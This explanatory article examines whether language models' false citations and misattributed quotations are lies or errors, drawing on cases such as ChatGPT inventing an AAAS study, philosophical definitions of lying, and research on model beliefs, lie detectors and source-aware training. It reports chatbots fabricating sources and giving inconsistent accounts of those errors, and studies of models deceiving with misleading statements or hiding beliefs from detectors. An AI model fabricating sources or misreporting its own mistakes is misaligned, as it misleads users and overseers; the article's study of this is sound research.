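# False Attribution by Language Models: Lie or Error

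## What a false attribution is, and the two explanations offered for it

A false attribution is a statement that credits a source with something it does not contain, or that names a source that does not exist. Human writers often make them, and so do language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which write by continuing the text they receive. A chatbot may credit a scientific society with a study nobody ran, or a journalist with a sentence she never spoke. The industry calls this "hallucination", its word for any false or unsupported output, whatever the cause. People disagree about the cause of false attributions. Some users call them lies, while others hold that a model cannot reliably identify where its information came from, and so cannot be lying about it.

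### A study nobody could find

An early case appeared on the Scholarly Kitchen, the blog of the Society for Scholarly Publishing, about six weeks after ChatGPT's release. In *Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?*, Phil Davis (2023), a publishing consultant who specialises in citation statistics, described asking ChatGPT about scientific controversies. He first asked whether childhood vaccination causes autism, and judged the answer sound. Then he asked whether tweets increase citations to scientific articles, a question he had worked on since graduate school. ChatGPT answered that there was evidence they could, and cited a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes *Science*. It said the study had found that tweeted articles had on average 9% more citations than untweeted ones.

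Davis knew the literature and had never heard of the study. He searched papers and AAAS press releases for about 20 minutes and found nothing. He also contacted Jeffrey Brainard, an editor at *Science* who covers science communication, and Brainard knew of no such finding either. Davis then asked ChatGPT for the source. It replied with an apology, stating that the claim was a mistake and that it could not find any AAAS study on the subject. When Davis asked how the mistake happened, its reply cited training data that ended in 2021. Davis pointed out that outdated training data does not explain a made-up study.

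Davis compared ChatGPT to a phone's autocomplete, which strings together statistically likely words. He concluded that everything ChatGPT writes is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech without concern for whether it is true. He defined a lie as an intentionally false statement made to deceive, and then argued that ChatGPT's admission and apology had turned the bullshit into a lie.

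The apology is weak evidence for that. ChatGPT had no search tool in January 2023, so it had not run the search that "I cannot find" implies. Other users got different replies to similar challenges. Natan Slifkin commented below the article that ChatGPT had cited several papers that did not exist and, when he asked, claimed that it never makes papers up. ChatGPT apologized after one error and denied making things up after another of the same kind, so neither reply is good evidence of whether it knew. Davis seems to have softened his view in the comments, where he wrote that ChatGPT "should not apologize for making up bullshit".

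### The parts of an attribution

The sentence about the AAAS claims that a certain study exists, that tweeted articles get 9% more citations, and that the study contains this finding. An attribution is correct when the source exists and contains what is attributed to it, whether or not that is true.

The content can be false even when the attribution is correct. If a chatbot states that a study from the late 1990s linked childhood vaccination to autism, the attribution is correct, but the study was wrong. The link between source and content can also be the only error, as when a statement credits a real book with a true fact that is not in the book. If a study does not exist, the link is false too, because the study contains nothing, but the content may still be true. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) published an account by an author whom Gemini had credited with interviews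 that never took place. Gemini invented the quotations, but they were close to the author's real views. When the author asked for details, Gemini supplied them, including the names of two programmes on ABC Radio National, an Australian public station.

An attribution can be tested for whether the source exists, whether the source contains the claim, and whether the claim is true. These three yes-or-no tests give six possible combinations rather than eight, because a source that does not exist cannot contain anything. Two of the six are correct attributions, one of a true claim and one of a false claim. The other four are false attributions, and in two of them the claim is true. A fact-checker who tests only whether the claim is true will miss those two, and one who tests only whether the source exists will miss the false attributions that cite a real source.

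The existence test has to cover the cited work as well as the organization it is attributed to, since the AAAS exists but the study does not. Marketplace's *Don't be surprised by AI chatbots creating fake citations* reports another case from 2023, in which ChatGPT put a law professor's name on a list of legal scholars accused of sexual harassment and gave as its source a March 2018 *Washington Post* article that doesn't exist. The reference looks safe because the newspaper is real. A quotation also has to match the source's words, whereas a paraphrase only has to match its meaning.

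### The kinds, and a book that contains several of them

In May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum, who runs a media nonprofit called the Sustainable Media Center, published *The Future of Truth*, a nonfiction book about the effect of AI on truth. Within a week, Benjamin Mullin of the *New York Times* reported that the sections the paper had reviewed contained more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations. Other newspapers reprinted his report, including the *Miami Herald*, which titled it *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*. Mullin asked the people credited with the quotations about them, and their answers differed.

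| Kind | What is real | What is false | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Often the institution | The study, article or person | The AAAS study of tweets and citations |
| Real source, invented words | The speaker or the book | The words | The Kara Swisher quotation in Rosenbaum's book |
| Real words, wrong work | The speaker and the words | The work named | Meredith Broussard's radio remark, credited to her book |
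| Merged findings | Some or all of the pieces | The join between them | Lee McIntyre's phrase, run together with words he did not use |

According to the book, technology journalist Kara Swisher compared the most sophisticated AI language model to a mirror that reflects our own morality back at us. She told the *Times* that she never said it. The book also credits two quotations to *How Emotions Are Made*, by Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University. Barrett replied that the quotations do not appear there and are also wrong, and that she would never use some of the vocabulary. The source exists, but the quotations fail both other tests.

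Broussard, a professor at New York University, did say the words quoted, in a 2023 interview with the radio show "Marketplace Tech". Rosenbaum's book places them in her *Artificial Unintelligence*, where they do not appear. This is a clear example of a spliced attribution, a false attribution that combines real pieces in a way no document does. The quotation from McIntyre, a philosopher at Boston University, is a less clear case. The first part is accurate. He had not said the second part verbatim, though he thought one might say it about his work without the quotation marks. A research finding would be spliced if it presented a sample from one paper and a percentage from another as a single result. The AAAS sentence may be such a splice, if the 9% came from another group's paper, but Davis did not trace the figure.

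Steve Fuller, who has written a book on post-truth and whom Rosenbaum interviewed, is less troubled by the mixing. He suggests in MediaPost's *Steve Fuller And The Trouble With Truth* (2026) that AI's recombined quotations "might end up producing something that effectively is the truth". McIntyre's case supports this a little, and Barrett's counts against it. But Fuller's point is about whether the content is true. A true sentence is still a false attribution if it is credited to the wrong person, and that person may have to answer for it.

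Inventions of this kind also turn up outside one book. *Did I Really Say That?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) is an account by a real person to whom a European journalist, with the help of AI, attributed invented words. Invented sources can be people too. In Techdirt's *hallucinations* section, Josh Richman listed five supposed experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months. None of the five exists. Richman blames AI, which is likely, but the articles alone cannot prove it.

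The same doubt applies to Rosenbaum's errors. He told the *Times* that he had used ChatGPT and Claude in research, writing and editing, but the *Times* report does not link any quotation to a particular chatbot, prompt or stage of the work. Five months later, in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) put the number of quotations that failed checking at 26 and wrote that AI had "fixed" some of them during editing. The errors could have entered the book in at least three ways. A chatbot may have made up a quotation when Rosenbaum was looking for one. It may have reworded a genuine quotation already in the manuscript, which is a copying failure and has little to do with memory. Or a person may have put a genuine line under the wrong title. The Daily Beast said the Broussard error came from AI tools mixing up sources, but Broussard thought it was either an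 AI hallucination or a misattributed quote.

The published errors are also a poor sample of what the chatbots produced. Rosenbaum recalls that the early errors were easy to catch: web addresses that led nowhere, false document numbers, and quotations with no source. Editors and proofreaders went through the book in five rounds, with more than 4,000 tracked changes. The errors they missed read smoothly and tended to involve real people and plausible wording, which nobody thought to check.

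### How a language model comes to name a source

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. After "a study by the American", words like "Association" or "Heart" would get high probabilities and "banana" almost none. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities at each step. The procedure doesn't look up any studies. A high probability means that a token tends to follow similar text, and the likely continuation is often but not always true.

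The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large amount of text from websites, books and articles, and at each position they compare its prediction with the word that came next. The usual penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, which is zero if the probability was 1 and very large if it was close to 0. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty. The weights come to encode grammar, many facts and what a citation looks like, including which institutions tend to appear in sentences about which subjects.

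After pretraining, a model continues documents and is awkward to talk to. Developers therefore train it further, on sample conversations and on judgements about which of two answers is better, so that it responds like a helpful assistant. Davis's comparison with autocomplete leaves out this further training. ChatGPT's apology probably owes a good deal to it, because raters tend to prefer answers that politely concede when a user objects. This is another reason to be careful about reading the apology as a confession.

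Whether a model answers from memory or from text in its input also matters. ChatGPT answered Davis from memory, using only what training had left in its weights. Many chatbots now also use retrieval, in which software fetches documents when a question is asked and adds them to the model's input. Retrieval provides text to check the answer against, but it does not rule out false attributions, since a model can misquote a page, credit one page with the content of another, or faithfully repeat a page that is wrong. If Rosenbaum's account is right, his "fixed" quotations are closer to the retrieval case, because the correct words were in the manuscript the chatbot was editing.

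### Lying, or failing to sort what it learned

Commenters on Davis's article had already set out both explanations in 2023. One is that the model lied. Definitions of lying differ, but nearly all of them require a speaker who believes the statement to be false. By those definitions, the model lied only if something in it functioned as that belief when it first answered, before anyone objected.

The other explanation is that the model cannot sort the text it learned from. Teresa Kubacka commented that ChatGPT has no notion of truth and so cannot lie, and that nobody can trace the patterns it has learned to a particular training example. Lou Mendola pointed to a lack of judgement about which sources are reliable. These are separate inabilities. Kubacka's remark about tracing concerns provenance, the record of which document a piece of information came from, while Mendola's concerns how far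 to trust the document. A person can have either weakness without the other. A doctor may know that a finding is solid but forget which journal it was in, while her patient remembers which website he read and trusts it too much.

The two inabilities should also produce different errors. Losing track of sources fits the Broussard quotation well, if a chatbot was responsible for it, because the speaker and the words are right and only the work is wrong. Poor judgement of reliability would lead a model to repeat false content from an actual document, quite possibly with a correct attribution. It could explain the AAAS study only if the model was repeating what somebody had already written about such a study. Marc Rossner, another commenter, thought this had happened and that ChatGPT was passing on somebody else's lie. Davis's search of the literature and AAAS press releases makes this less likely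 but doesn't rule it out, because the training text included much more.

A speaker who has forgotten a source can still lie about it. Suppose someone knows she cannot remember where she read a figure but names a respected journal anyway. She has made a claim that she knows she has no basis for. The inability explanation therefore competes with the lying explanation only if the model has lost the source and contains no sign that the source is missing. If it does contain such a sign, both explanations could be true of the same sentence. Davis's transcript is not enough to determine which of these happened, because the words would have been the same in each case.

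## What lying requires

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying, but most start from the same traditional definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) divides it into four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The third condition is easy to apply to chatbots, since their users are people who can understand the answers. The other three are harder to apply, and philosophers dispute each of them.

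### The disputed conditions

A statement needs words or other conventional signs, so nodding in answer to a question counts but faking a limp doesn't. This means nobody can lie by leaving something out. If a chatbot gives a figure without mentioning that it has no source for it, the omission may well mislead, but it is not a lie. An actor's lines and ironic remarks are also statements, so many philosophers instead require an assertion, which is roughly a statement that the speaker puts forward as true. Charles Fried holds that a speaker who asserts something implicitly promises that it is true. Andreas Stokke holds that the speaker proposes that everyone in the conversation accept it from then on.

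The belief condition requires only that the speaker think the statement is false, even if it is true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is with his cousins, but the man happens to be in the cemetery. Ibbieta lied by the traditional definition, although what he said was true. Some philosophers add that a lie must also be false, but this makes little difference here because false attributions are false already.

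A more important dispute is how strongly the speaker must disbelieve what she says. The traditional definition requires her to believe that the statement is false. Thomas Carson thinks it is enough that she believes it is probably false, or even that she doesn't believe it is true. Seana Shiffrin likewise counts people as liars if they assert something without qualification when they have no view on whether it is true. These broader definitions cover many more citations, because they include those made by someone who has no idea whether the journal published the study, and the traditional definition does not.

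Philosophers have argued most about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Carson imagines a student who cheated on an exam and denies it to the dean. The dean only punishes students who confess, and the student does not intend the dean to believe him. Carson calls this a lie because the student vouches for the truth of his words. Some critics reply that the student does intend to deceive, and others that he can't vouch for a statement when he thinks the dean already knows it is false. Bernard Williams keeps an intention to deceive in the definition, but the speaker need only intend to mislead the listener about what the speaker believes.

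If Carson is right, a chatbot could lie without intending to deceive anyone. But nearly all the definitions in the encyclopedia entry would still require it to have some attitude to the truth of its words. One exception defines a lie as any behaviour whose function is to give others false information. Even this definition would not clearly cover the study that ChatGPT credited to the AAAS, since OpenAI did not build ChatGPT to misinform people about citation rates.

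### Misleading statements and honest errors

A speaker who gets something wrong in good faith has not lied. A politician who announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, has made an honest error if no such weapons exist.

A person can also mislead someone by telling the truth. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. On the traditional definition, Mary has not lied, because she believes what she said, though a few philosophers would call it a lie.

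Deception is broader than lying because it doesn't require a false statement, or any statement at all. Packing a suitcase, for example, can convince a thief that a house will soon be empty. But deception has to succeed, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open-source language models and found that some reliably deceived with misleading statements that were not false.

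A citation can also mislead while being accurate. Suppose a chatbot answers Davis's question about tweets by writing that a large trial has measured their effect on citations, and the trial exists but found no effect. The attribution is correct and would pass a fact-check, but many readers would still conclude that the trial had found an effect.

Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone can deceive by accident. Carson reserves "deceive" for intentional cases and uses "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without intent. By his definition, the AAAS answer would have misled any reader who believed it, whether or not ChatGPT intended to mislead.

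### The argument that a model cannot lie

Some people think a chatbot's false citations could never be lies. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Lying requires an assertion, a belief that the assertion is false, and an intention to deceive.
2. A language model makes no assertions and has no beliefs or intentions.
3. Therefore a language model cannot lie.

Teresa Kubacka gives a short version of this argument in her comment on Davis's article. The conclusion follows from the premises. On the traditional definition, a model that lacks any one of the three things isn't lying, so a critic has to argue that it has all three. Carson and others who don't think lying requires an intention to deceive would reject part of the first premise, but most of the debate is about the second.

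An honest error requires a belief, just as a lie does. If ChatGPT has no beliefs, it neither lied about the AAAS nor made an honest mistake, a consequence that people defending chatbots may not want.

### Whether a chatbot asserts anything

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, chatbots have the function of informing people. Pretraining may only give a model the function of producing probable text, but further training can give it the function of producing true or informative sentences. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words, such as asking questions, giving warnings and telling stories, and people object to a false sentence in an answer but not in a story. Third, chatbots behave much as people do after asserting something. They defend the claim, give reasons for it and withdraw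 it under challenge, as ChatGPT did with Davis.

Williams and Bayne collect the objections that chatbots may not understand their words, may lack beliefs and intentions, may be unable to track what their listeners think, and may not be subject to the norms of assertion. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn developed the last objection in the most detail. They argue that a speaker can assert only if others can sanction it for breaking the norms. This requires that others keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. They illustrate the last requirement with a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. The thermometer responds to its record, but losing people's trust is not bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn think current chatbots are in the same position.

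Williams and Bayne consider two compromises and reject both. The first is that the chatbot speaks on behalf of someone else, as a child does when her father sends her to the shop for flour. But ChatGPT was not passing on the view of anyone at OpenAI about tweets, so it is hard to say whose assertion it would be. The second is that users are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who asserts things. Williams and Bayne object that the only real difference between a chatbot and a calculator would then be that the chatbot is a better prop.

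They propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today meets some of the requirements for assertion but not others, and they think the same is true of chatbots, though with a different mix. If assertion comes in degrees, lying probably does too, and the question of whether a chatbot lied may not have a yes-or-no answer.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) puts less weight on whether model output counts as assertion. If assertion requires intentions and models have none, we can call their output "quasi-assertion", but the attitudes behind a statement may make no difference to how listeners get knowledge from it. Travellers learn about a gate change from an airport loudspeaker whether a person or a computer makes the announcement. This is a good reason to hold a chatbot's citations to the same standard of accuracy as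 a person's, but it doesn't help to decide whether a false citation is a lie, because lying depends on the speaker's attitudes.

Some evidence suggests that models at least represent the norm. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) examined how models interpret a speaker named Robin, using four possible utterances in each of 12 situations. It compared the models' expectations with several rules about what Robin may say, such as that she may say anything true, or that she may assert only what her evidence justifies. The expectations best matched the rule that she may assert only what she believes. This weakens the objection that models have no grasp of the norms of assertion. But liars understand those norms too, so the result doesn't show whether a model follows them when it names a source.

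### Whether a model believes anything

The best-known argument that language models lack beliefs starts from how they work. Emily Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot", which stitches together word sequences without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare model only predicts which words follow which, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether those words are true.

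Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this confuses what a system aims at with how it gets there. An investor who cares only about her returns still needs beliefs about companies to make money. In the same way, keeping track of what is true could help a model predict the next word. They regard whether models have beliefs as a largely empirical question, because some tasks put little or no pressure on a system to track the truth, and some even favour systems that don't. In a later paper, Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the claim that memorization and shallow shortcuts fully explain what models do.

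Levinstein and Herrmann also showed how hard it is to measure a model's beliefs. They used probes, which are small programs meant to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. They trained the probes on labelled statements about animals, cities and other subjects, using Meta's LLaMA 30b model. On new statements about science, the probes were right about 83% of the time at the model's last layer. When Levinstein and Herrmann added "not" to such statements, accuracy fell to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Training on the original science statements and on negated statements about companies only raised it to 53%. The probes had probably learned to detect something that often goes along with truth, so the model may still have had beliefs that they missed.

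Later experiments were more encouraging. Williams and Bayne cite work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found patterns of activity in two Llama models that tracked whether statements were true. When they shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. A state like this is a functional belief, meaning that it varies with whether the model takes something to be true and affects what the model does. The definitions of lying above do not depend on whether the model also has any experience of believing.

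Researchers can also look for functional beliefs in a model's answers alone. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, estimated a single number from a model's outputs, treated it as a degree of belief, and tested whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. He found that highly capable models are usefully described as having beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, attributes a belief to a model when the model's answers to related questions agree. Larger models passed these checks more often.

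These results make it hard to maintain that models have no beliefs at all, but they don't settle whether a model has a belief about a particular source. A model could have a steady belief that Paris is the capital of France, which appears in a great many documents, but no steady belief about whether the AAAS ever studied tweets.

### Intentions, and whose they are

Intention can also have a functional definition. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines the intention behind an action by the agent's reasons for choosing it. The definition uses structural causal influence models, which formally represent how decisions and other factors cause outcomes. The paper also shows how to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour.

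To apply this test to a citation, we could vary whether naming a source would help convince the user. If the model names the AAAS only when doing so would help, persuasion is plausibly one of its reasons. If it names the AAAS either way, the cause is probably something else, such as a habit of producing text that looks like a scientific answer. Davis's conversation doesn't include such a comparison. The test would also have to distinguish intending a false belief, which the traditional definition requires, from causing one as a side effect of another aim. For example, training might have given ChatGPT the aim of writing answers that people rate highly.

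Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, think a chatbot does not literally have beliefs or intentions. They say it plays a character, usually a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, and the beliefs and intentions belong to the character. They accept that a chatbot therefore cannot literally lie or make an honest mistake, but they keep the distinction by applying it to the role. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it says that France are the champions. It is playing someone in 2018 who is telling the truth as they know it. A chatbot can also play a deceiver, or it can simply make things up.

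They suggest telling these cases apart by generating the answer many times. Made-up answers will vary a lot in meaning, while answers based on wrong information in the weights will stay about the same. Deceptive answers may also be stable, but they should change with what the listener knows. For example, a dishonest car dealer lies about the car's age to a buyer who doesn't know it, and about the mileage to a buyer who doesn't know that. Someone who plays both buyers in separate conversations can detect the lies.

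This is useful for citations because it doesn't require anyone to settle what a belief is. If ChatGPT had named the AAAS in one answer, a Dutch university in the next and a journal in a third, it would probably have been making the source up. But Shanahan and colleagues write about models before any training with human feedback, and they say it is unclear how far the role-play view still applies after such training, which today's chatbots have had a great deal of. The role-play view also does little to protect users, since a false citation does the same damage whether the chatbot or its character is responsible.

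### What a citation claims about the speaker

Suppose a student writes that sleep improves memory and cites a 2019 study in a footnote. The footnote credits the study with the claim and implies that the student got the claim from it. Readers rely on footnotes as a sign that the writer consulted the source.

A speaker can therefore believe the content and still lie about having a source for it. She can also mislead with a correct citation. If the student copied the footnote from another essay and never opened the study, the study may well support her sentence, but she didn't get the claim from it. On the traditional definition, she has misled her readers without lying, as Mary did to John. She would have lied if she had written "I have read this study".

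Four students can produce the same false footnote in different ways.

| Student | What the student believes about the footnote | Traditional definition | If not believing it true is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misremembers which study it was | The study supports the claim | Honest error | Honest error |
| Invents a study for a true claim | There is no such study | Lie | Lie |
| Guesses a likely study and hopes | It might support the claim | Not a lie about the study | Lie |
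| Writes the footnote for a character in a novel | There is no such study | Not a lie | Not a lie |

A student who writes that sleep improves memory and cites a study she invented has lied, even though the claim is true, because she believes the footnote is false and wants her teacher to accept it. If she had only misremembered the source, she would have been careless at worst.

The student who guesses is the hardest case. She doesn't believe that the footnote is wrong, so it is not a lie under the traditional definition. Shiffrin would count it as one, since the student asserts it without qualification and has no view on whether it is true. Carson's answer depends on which version of his condition we use. If she must think the footnote probably false, she has lied if she gives her guess a 20% chance of being right, but not if she gives it 60%. Carson also requires a lie to be false, although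 he is willing to drop this, so a correct guess might not be a lie. Her implied claim, that she got the information from that study, is easier to judge. She knows it is false, so she misleads her readers even if her guess is right.

Like the inventing student, the student writing a novel believes that the study does not exist, but she isn't asserting the footnote or trying to make anyone believe it. The same goes for a chatbot when a user asks it for a story with scholarly footnotes. A novel's readers know that it is fiction, but Davis asked a factual question and had no reason to expect a character. The role-play view therefore does not put every chatbot answer in this category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on the traditional definition, a novelist lies if she wants readers to take an invented story for a disguised true one, so calling something fiction does not rule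 out a lie.

### The definitions that AI researchers use

AI researchers usually work with simpler definitions than philosophers do. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that came out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, calls a system dishonest when it states something it "believes" to be false, and incompetent when it states something false that it assesses to be true. This definition of dishonesty is easier to test because it leaves out the intention to deceive, but applying it requires knowing what the system assesses to be true. Where researchers can't find that out, *The Singapore Consensus* calls honesty "operationally undefined".

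On this definition, the student who guesses is neither dishonest nor incompetent, because she has not assessed the footnote as true or false. The student who invents a study may count as honest if a researcher tests only what she thinks about sleep and memory. To judge a citation, the researcher has to find out what the system assesses to be true about the source.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, take a different approach and define lying by a motive that the experimenter supplies. In some of their prompts they told the model to lie, for example about the capital of Australia. In others they gave it a reason to, such as the role of a salesperson who must sell a product at any cost. They then define two probabilities:

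- P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)
- P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

P(truth) is the probability that the model gives a correct answer when someone simply asks the question. P(truth | lying intent) is the same probability when the prompt supplies a motive to lie. For example, if a model answered correctly 95% of the time normally and 10% of the time when told to lie, its hallucination rate would be 5% and its lying rate 90%. The definition makes most sense for questions the model can answer, as Huan and colleagues recognize. Otherwise, some of the wrong answers under the lying prompt would have been wrong anyway.

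This works well for studying lies a model is told to tell. Huan and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They ranked its 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how much each contributed to lying. Switching off the top 12 reduced lying to about the level of ordinary hallucination, which is good evidence that the model had the correct answer available and that something specific was replacing it.

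But the definition can't identify a lie in an ordinary conversation. Davis did not tell ChatGPT to deceive him or give it anything to sell. Under these formulas, the AAAS study it named for him is a hallucination because the prompt contained no motive. It would remain one even if researchers found clear evidence that ChatGPT represented the study as nonexistent while naming it. People often invent footnotes without anyone telling them to, because a footnote makes an essay look better. Training could give a model a similar tendency, and a definition that requires the motive to be in the prompt would miss it.

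All of these definitions except the prompt-based one leave open the factual question of what a model represents as true about a source when it names it. If the model represents the source as containing the claim, it resembles the student who misremembers. If it represents the source as nonexistent, it has the belief that a lie requires, and the remaining dispute is about assertion and intention. It may also have no settled representation either way, like the student who guesses, or it may represent its own uncertainty and name the source anyway.

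In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on models instructed to lie and on 13 others trained to hold hidden beliefs. All four were better at detecting instructed lies in more capable models. On the models with hidden beliefs, every detector that relied on internal activity or output probabilities did much worse. Cooney concludes that such detectors cannot yet support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

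## Why a model does not remember where it read something

A language model's weights contain no list of the documents it learned from. Every training document adjusts the same set of numbers, and nothing marks which document caused which change. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, states that a model's weights do not link back to the training data by default. Researchers have tried to build in such a link, with some success.

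### What the training text leaves out

Suppose a small journal, K, publishes a study finding that tweeted articles get more citations. A news site reports it, a blogger summarises it, and a few people repeat it on forums. A developer later collects all these pages as training data.

Pretraining penalizes a model only for how poorly it predicts the next token. Training on a forum post that reads "tweeting your paper gets you more citations" makes the model better at producing that claim. The post doesn't mention who published the study, so the model can't learn that from it.

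Even the original article may not do much to help a model link a finding to its source. The journal's name often appears only at the top of the page or in the web address, thousands of words before the finding. Developers also cut long documents into pieces, and the piece with the finding may not include the name. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) cites a large audit that found licensing and attribution details get lost on the way into training pipelines.

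Texts that make the same claim push the model's weights in a similar direction for that claim. Their effect is much less consistent for the source, which most of them leave out. The model is also trained on plenty of other text about research publishing, which often mentions well-known journals. As a result, it learns which claims and which journals belong to the topic much better than it learns which journal published which claim.

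A model can learn the link between a claim and its source when enough documents repeat it. Most models can credit the theory of natural selection to *On the Origin of Species*, because a huge number of texts mention the two together. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), which examines the citations that models generate, notes that highly cited publications appear far more often in training text than niche or recent ones, and that a model may learn rare information only partially or not at all. A finding and its journal are also mentioned together less often than separately. Thousands of pages may mention the journal and dozens may mention the finding, while only two or three mention both.

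### A spliced attribution in numbers

In an example with invented numbers, a user asks a model whether tweets increase citations. The model gives a probability of 0.4 to naming J, a famous journal that often appears in discussions of research. It gives a probability of 0.3 to stating c, the claim that tweeted articles get 9% more citations, which J never reported.

The probability that the answer credits c to J is the probability of naming J multiplied by the probability of stating c once J is in the text:

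- P(J and c) = P(J) × P(c | J)

If the model has learned no link between J and c, naming J doesn't change the probability of c, so P(c | J) is still 0.3. The probability of the spliced attribution is then 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, or about one answer in eight. If the model has learned which findings J published, P(c | J) might be 0.01, and the probability falls to 0.004.

Now suppose that c really came from K, and that the model names K with probability 0.05. Without a link between c and K, the correct pair has a probability of 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. The false attribution is eight times as likely as the true one because J is more famous. The model can know the claim and both journals well and still get the source wrong nearly every time.

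We can use the same numbers to calculate how strongly training favors learning the link. If a training document states c and then names K, a model without the link gives K a probability of 0.05 and gets a penalty of −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. With the link, it might give K a probability of 0.9, for a penalty of about 0.1. This large reduction is only available in documents that name K after stating the claim, so a forum post that never mentions K does not train the model to learn the link.

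Real models are more complicated, since they may learn a link partially and their probabilities change with every word of the question. But the calculation shows that a false attribution can arise without any aim to deceive. It also complicates the test Shanahan and colleagues proposed, of generating an answer many times to see whether it varies. If J had a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.4, the model would name J almost every time, and the attribution would look like a stable memory even though the model had never connected J with the claim.

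### Teaching a model to cite what it read

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train a model to link facts to their sources, in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They generated 100,000 short documents of facts about invented people, such as where someone studied or worked. Each document covered at least two people, and each fact appeared in only one document. They gave every document an identifier made from pieces of the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They then continued pretraining TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion weights, on the documents and their identifiers.

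Next they trained the model to answer questions and give the identifier of the supporting document. They used only half the documents for this step and tested the model on the other half. The model therefore had to recall identifiers it had seen in pretraining but had never practised citing.

How well the model cited its sources depended heavily on where Khalifa and colleagues put the document identifier. When it appeared once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model learned the facts but cited poorly. They suspect that an identifier at the end becomes associated with the whole document, whereas a question supplies only one fact. When they repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. Placing the identifier once at the end also worked reasonably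 well if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it. Repeating the identifier increased the pretraining text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

The model also needed to see each document several times, with its sentences in a different order each time. When Khalifa and colleagues instead copied individual facts into other documents, the model got better at answering but no better at citing. Repetition on the web probably also makes a claim easier to recall without making its origin any clearer.

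To save computing time, developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence. In early experiments, Khalifa and colleagues found that this led the model to associate a document's identifier with facts from neighbouring documents, which made its citations much less accurate. They fixed the problem by blocking attention across document boundaries. If journal names behave like identifiers, packing could also cause some false attributions in ordinary models, but they did not test this.

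Invented biographies are much tidier than real documents. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the same thing with Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, plus a set of fictional documents that the models could not have seen. They used titles as identifiers and worked mainly with two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 model. The results below are for the larger one, which has 7 billion weights.

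Adding the title at the end of each piece of text barely helped. On questions about scientific papers, 2.4% of the model's citations were correct. Repeating the title after each fact, as Khalifa and colleagues had done, gave 2.5%. The model had learned to connect the title only with the exact wording of the text, but real questions often require a model to paraphrase or combine facts.

Huang and colleagues then had other language models write new training text that restated the facts in many forms. Some of it consisted of questions about the contents of a named document, to train the model to recall facts when given their source. The rest consisted of answers that combined several documents, with the right title after each statement, to train the model to recall the source when given a fact. After training on both kinds, 32.6% of the model's citations on scientific papers were correct.

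The order of fact and source matters because a model predicts text in one direction. A sentence that begins "A study in K found" trains it to produce the finding after seeing the source, K. To cite a source for a claim it has just made, the model has to produce the source from the claim. Models often fail to reverse what they have learned, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues called the reversal curse. In *Cite Pretrain*, training a model to produce the source from the fact gave 30.8% correct citations on scientific papers, compared with 23.6% for training in the opposite direction.

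Repetition alone does not have the same effect as variety. Huang and colleagues tested how often the model could name a fictional document when they showed it the full text, and how often it could do so from a question and its own answer:

| Training text | Correct title from the full document | Correct title from the question and its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Title added at the end | 27.0% | 7.8% |
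| The same text, repeated more often | 74.6% | 6.0% |
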